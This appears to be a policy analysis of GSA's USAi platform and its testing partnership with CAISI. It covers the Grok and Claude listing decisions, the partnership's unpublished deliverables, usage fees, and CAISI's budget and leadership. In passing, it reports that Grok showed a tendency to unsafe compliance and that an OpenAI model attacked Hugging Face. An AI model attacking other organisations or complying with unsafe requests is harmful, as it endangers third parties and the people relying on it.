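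Agencies now pay for what they use, so they have a new reason to measure it. Under the $1 deal, an agency could ignore how much text Claude wrote for each letter. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites analysts who warn that usage-based costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill.

### What decided each case

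| | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Test results made public | Grok 4 acceptable within guidelines (September 2025); tendency to unsafe compliance (reported February 2026) | None given as a reason for removal or return |
| Place on USAi | Absent at launch and in February 2026; probably still absent in November | Removed 27 February 2026; restored after the injunction of 26 March |
| OneGov deal | 42 cents until March 2027 | $1 deal ended in February; in force again by September; 40% discount from October |
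| Main reason for its status on USAi | Safety concerns, according to unnamed people | The President's order, then a court's |

The Grok decision is the better evidence that GSA's tests have some effect. The safety team's concerns seem to have kept a politically well-connected company off the platform, even after someone had ordered its logo put on the website. But agencies could still buy the same company's models through OneGov, where there is no USAi console to show them warnings. An agency could reasonably have taken the 42-cent offer as a sign that GSA was satisfied with Grok.

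One argument for having two standards is that USAi is GSA's own service, so GSA answers for what happens on it, whereas an agency that buys a product becomes responsible for testing it for its own use. This argument holds only if the agency knows what GSA found. GSA could have attached the team's warning to the OneGov offer and left each agency to decide, but it does not appear to have published the report.

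GSA admitted Claude to USAi under a procedure that requires models to pass its evaluations, and later removed it in a day for reasons unrelated to them. Agencies can't prevent such removals, but they can prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready. In March 2026 USAi offered neither Grok nor Claude, and an agency could not have learned from the list of models alone that the reasons were so different. GSA could help by stating whether each missing model failed a test, is waiting for one, or is absent for some other reason.

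These two cases show that a model can be on the price list while safety concerns keep it off USAi, and that a model can lose its place without failing a test, but not how often either happens. Both made the news because they were unusual and involved powerful people, and test results may well have determined most of GSA's less publicized decisions about other models.

Neither case shows how well the partnership with CAISI works, since both disputes began before the agreement of 18 March. Claude was still off USAi on the day GSA and CAISI announced the agreement, eight days before the injunction. On the announced terms, CAISI's help would probably not have changed either outcome, because CAISI has no authority over OneGov offers and cannot keep a model on USAi against a President's order. It could have helped GSA measure how much more readily Grok complied with unsafe requests than its rivals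 did, which would have been useful to any agency considering the 42-cent offer.

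## What the partnership had delivered by December 2026

By early December 2026, more than eight months after the announcement, neither GSA nor NIST appears to have published anything it credits to the partnership. The March releases and the press coverage of them seem to be the only public documents about it.

| Promise | Public product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and advice on method for GSA | None | Unknown; CAISI could be giving both in private |
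| Help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks | None | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Hands-on tests in federal workflows | No results | Apparently unpublished; unclear whether any tests took place |
| Guidelines and checklists for other agencies | None | Apparently unpublished, probably unfinished |
| Guidelines for testing before deployment | None | Apparently unpublished, probably unfinished |
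| Tools for measuring performance after deployment | None | Apparently unreleased; unclear whether work has begun |

Some existing products resemble these deliverables but did not come from the partnership. CAISI's draft on benchmarks and NIST's report on statistical models were published before the two agencies signed the agreement. NIST issued its draft on measuring uplift afterwards, in November, but does not appear to have linked it to GSA or USAi. The usage records in the USAi console date from 2025.

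Palmer said in October that he was standardising telemetry for USAi, FedScoop reported. That could make it easier to measure models in use, because agencies' records would be comparable. But FedScoop didn't connect the work to CAISI, and USAi's partnerships page listed no CAISI tools that month.

### Unpublished or undone

The lack of published results is weak evidence that nobody ran the workflow tests. GSA already keeps its admission scores out of public view, and it could have run the tests and put the results in the USAi console, where only agencies can see them. CAISI staff could also have spent the whole summer helping GSA pick benchmarks without either agency announcing it.

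The guidelines and checklists are meant for other agencies, and general advice on testing contains little that needs to be secret. NIST often publishes such documents as drafts for comment, so the absence of even a public draft suggests that they weren't finished, although GSA could have circulated them inside the government.

CAISI also had a reason to keep test results private. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

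In November an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The pause evidently had exceptions, since CAISI released assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and the uplift draft in November. It might explain why no results for models on USAi are public, but it doesn't explain well why the checklist is missing, because a checklist wouldn't reveal what any model can do.

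In its March release, GSA mentioned the two agencies' "shared commitment to transparency". They could easily act on that commitment by stating which of the six items they have finished, even if they keep the results private.

### How many agencies use USAi, and what they pay

More than 25 federal agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*. The figures came from Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator. If all 16 joined, the total would pass 40, but GSA does not appear to have said how many did. A count of agencies is also a rough measure of reach, because an agency with ten people trying out the chatbot counts as much as one with ten thousand regular users. (A Maryland company called (US)AI, which won a OneGov contract in October 2026,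 is not the USAi platform.)

When Lynch spoke, agencies still paid nothing for USAi. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) had reported in April that this would soon end, and MeriTalk reported that GSA updated its website on 1 September to show a price. Agencies would now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning a charge for the platform plus whatever the model companies bill for the agency's use.

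FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reported that GSA did not answer questions about the amounts. In October, USAi's page still said that the free trial was over and that GSA was working out the rates. Unless GSA had told them privately, agencies knew the formula but not the price when the fiscal year began on 1 October.

An agency can still estimate what the service would be worth to it. In the earlier example, GSA's shared tests spared each agency 300 hours of work per model. If a specialist's time costs $100 an hour, that is $30,000 a model. The agency can then add what it would save on purchasing and security approval, and compare the total with the fee. Because agencies have cheap alternatives, such as Gemini for 47 cents through OneGov, GSA's testing is one of the main things the platform fee buys.

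Palmer's main argument for paying is that it saves time. An agency that brings in its own AI system needs an "authority to operate", a formal security approval that can take months, and often runs a long trial as well. He argued that agencies then end up with separate, inconsistent pilots, and that newer models may make a trial irrelevant by the time it ends. He contrasted GSA's shared approach with the government's move to cloud computing, which he said took decades.

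The saving on security approvals is plausible, though Palmer was promoting a service that GSA now charges for, and FedScoop's report includes no figures on how much time agencies have saved. He is right that a year-long trial of one model is likely to be out of date by the time it ends, but rapid change is also a reason to run short tests more often.

GSA's Whitman acknowledged that a shared service has "drawbacks" and said that USAi is for general use cases, FedScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, he also said that GSA needed to learn what return agencies were getting before it could decide how large a team to employ, and that AI access is hard to price when some customers use far more than others. He wanted an office with enough staff to avoid "a sub-quality product". The fee has to pay for that staff, but GSA has trouble showing agencies what they get in return.

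### CAISI's agreements with AI companies

CAISI has commitments that have little to do with USAi. MeriTalk reported that CAISI announced security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it said it had renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a statement by CAISI's director, Chris Fall, stressing what testing could reveal about the "national security implications" of the most advanced models.

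CAISI therefore has a testing relationship with all three companies whose models the USAi API offered in November. This could help GSA if CAISI sees new models early and the companies let it share what it learns, but neither agency has said that this happens. In May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the newer agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's commentary *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Removing a web page doesn't end an agreement, so the testing may well have continued.

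The administration added a further layer of testing on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also calls for developers to submit new models for voluntary review, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Reuters reported that CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, but did not specify that role.

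In the White House framework, "before deployment" means before a company releases a model to its customers, while in the agreement with GSA it means before an agency gives a model to its staff, which may be months after release. The two kinds of testing need different tasks but rely on the same small group of specialists.

### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, according to the Associated Press.

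IFP, a think tank that argues for a larger CAISI, estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The loan is the part of CAISI's funding closest to the work with GSA, since one of its stated purposes was "the secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government". It covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the money may have run out in September 2026.

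Neither CAISI nor NIST appears to have published a staff count. IFP uses about $350,000 a year as the midpoint for the full cost of one technical employee, and expects senior researchers to cost more. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computing. The actual number could be higher, since many staff will cost less, but it is unlikely to be in the hundreds. The Associated Press reported that the center has lost staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that recruiting testers is difficult because they can earn much more in the private sector.

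The administration asked Congress in its fiscal 2027 budget request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that a bare-bones center would need $26 million, and that one able to do everything in the AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

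A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily help GSA. NIST told its advisers that the increase would pay for work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI, but did not list help for federal buyers. Recent events have also added to the pressure for such work. Obernolte cited the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face as proof of how urgent CAISI's work had become.

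### Changes at the top

CAISI had three heads between April and July. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was reportedly forced out in April after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and CAISI accounts for about 0.6% of NIST's 2026 budget.

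On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

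It is unclear whether the three officials formally moved. On 8 November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement is looser than a transfer and could be either a first step towards one or a substitute for it.

*Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 20 November that Cairncross, one of the two intended supervisors, was leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would take over on an acting basis. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would instead run the office until the Senate had considered Davies for the job. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and, since October, the administration's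 AI czar. He may have inherited Cairncross's share of responsibility for CAISI, but the White House does not appear to have confirmed this.

### What the changes could mean for GSA

Neither GSA nor NIST has said how these changes affect their joint work, so their likely effects are a matter of inference.

Closer ties to the White House could help. The agreement with GSA carries out part of the President's AI Action Plan, and Kratsios has publicly supported more resources for CAISI. GSA can't make other agencies use a checklist, but the White House could tell them to. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also expected the new arrangement to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

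A slowdown seems more likely in the short run. Officials who answer to the White House on hacking and bioweapons will probably put those subjects ahead of benefits letters, and with good reason, since the possible harm is much greater. Frequent leadership changes also make it harder to get a document approved. A new director may want to revise a draft that the last one accepted, and an acting director with all of NIST to run has little time to settle disputes over the wording of a draft.

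The other concern is CAISI's independence. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. For GSA, the risk would be greatest when a company the administration favours does poorly or one it dislikes does well. The risk existed before, because CAISI already belonged to a department run by a political appointee, but a shorter chain of command makes interference easier. An agency that never sees the underlying results can't tell whether interference has happened.

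Lack of money is a weaker excuse for the missing guidelines than for missing tests. Testing is a permanent expense because GSA keeps adding new models. Having two experts work on a checklist for three months would cost about $175,000 at IFP's rate, less than 2% of CAISI's annual funding. The experts' time is probably harder to find than the money.

GSA could try to pay CAISI for some of that time. IFP notes that other agencies can pay CAISI for evaluation work, though it considers this a stopgap. If USAi's fee rules allow it, GSA could charge the cost of the checklist to the platform's users. Split among 41 agencies, that would be about $4,300 each.
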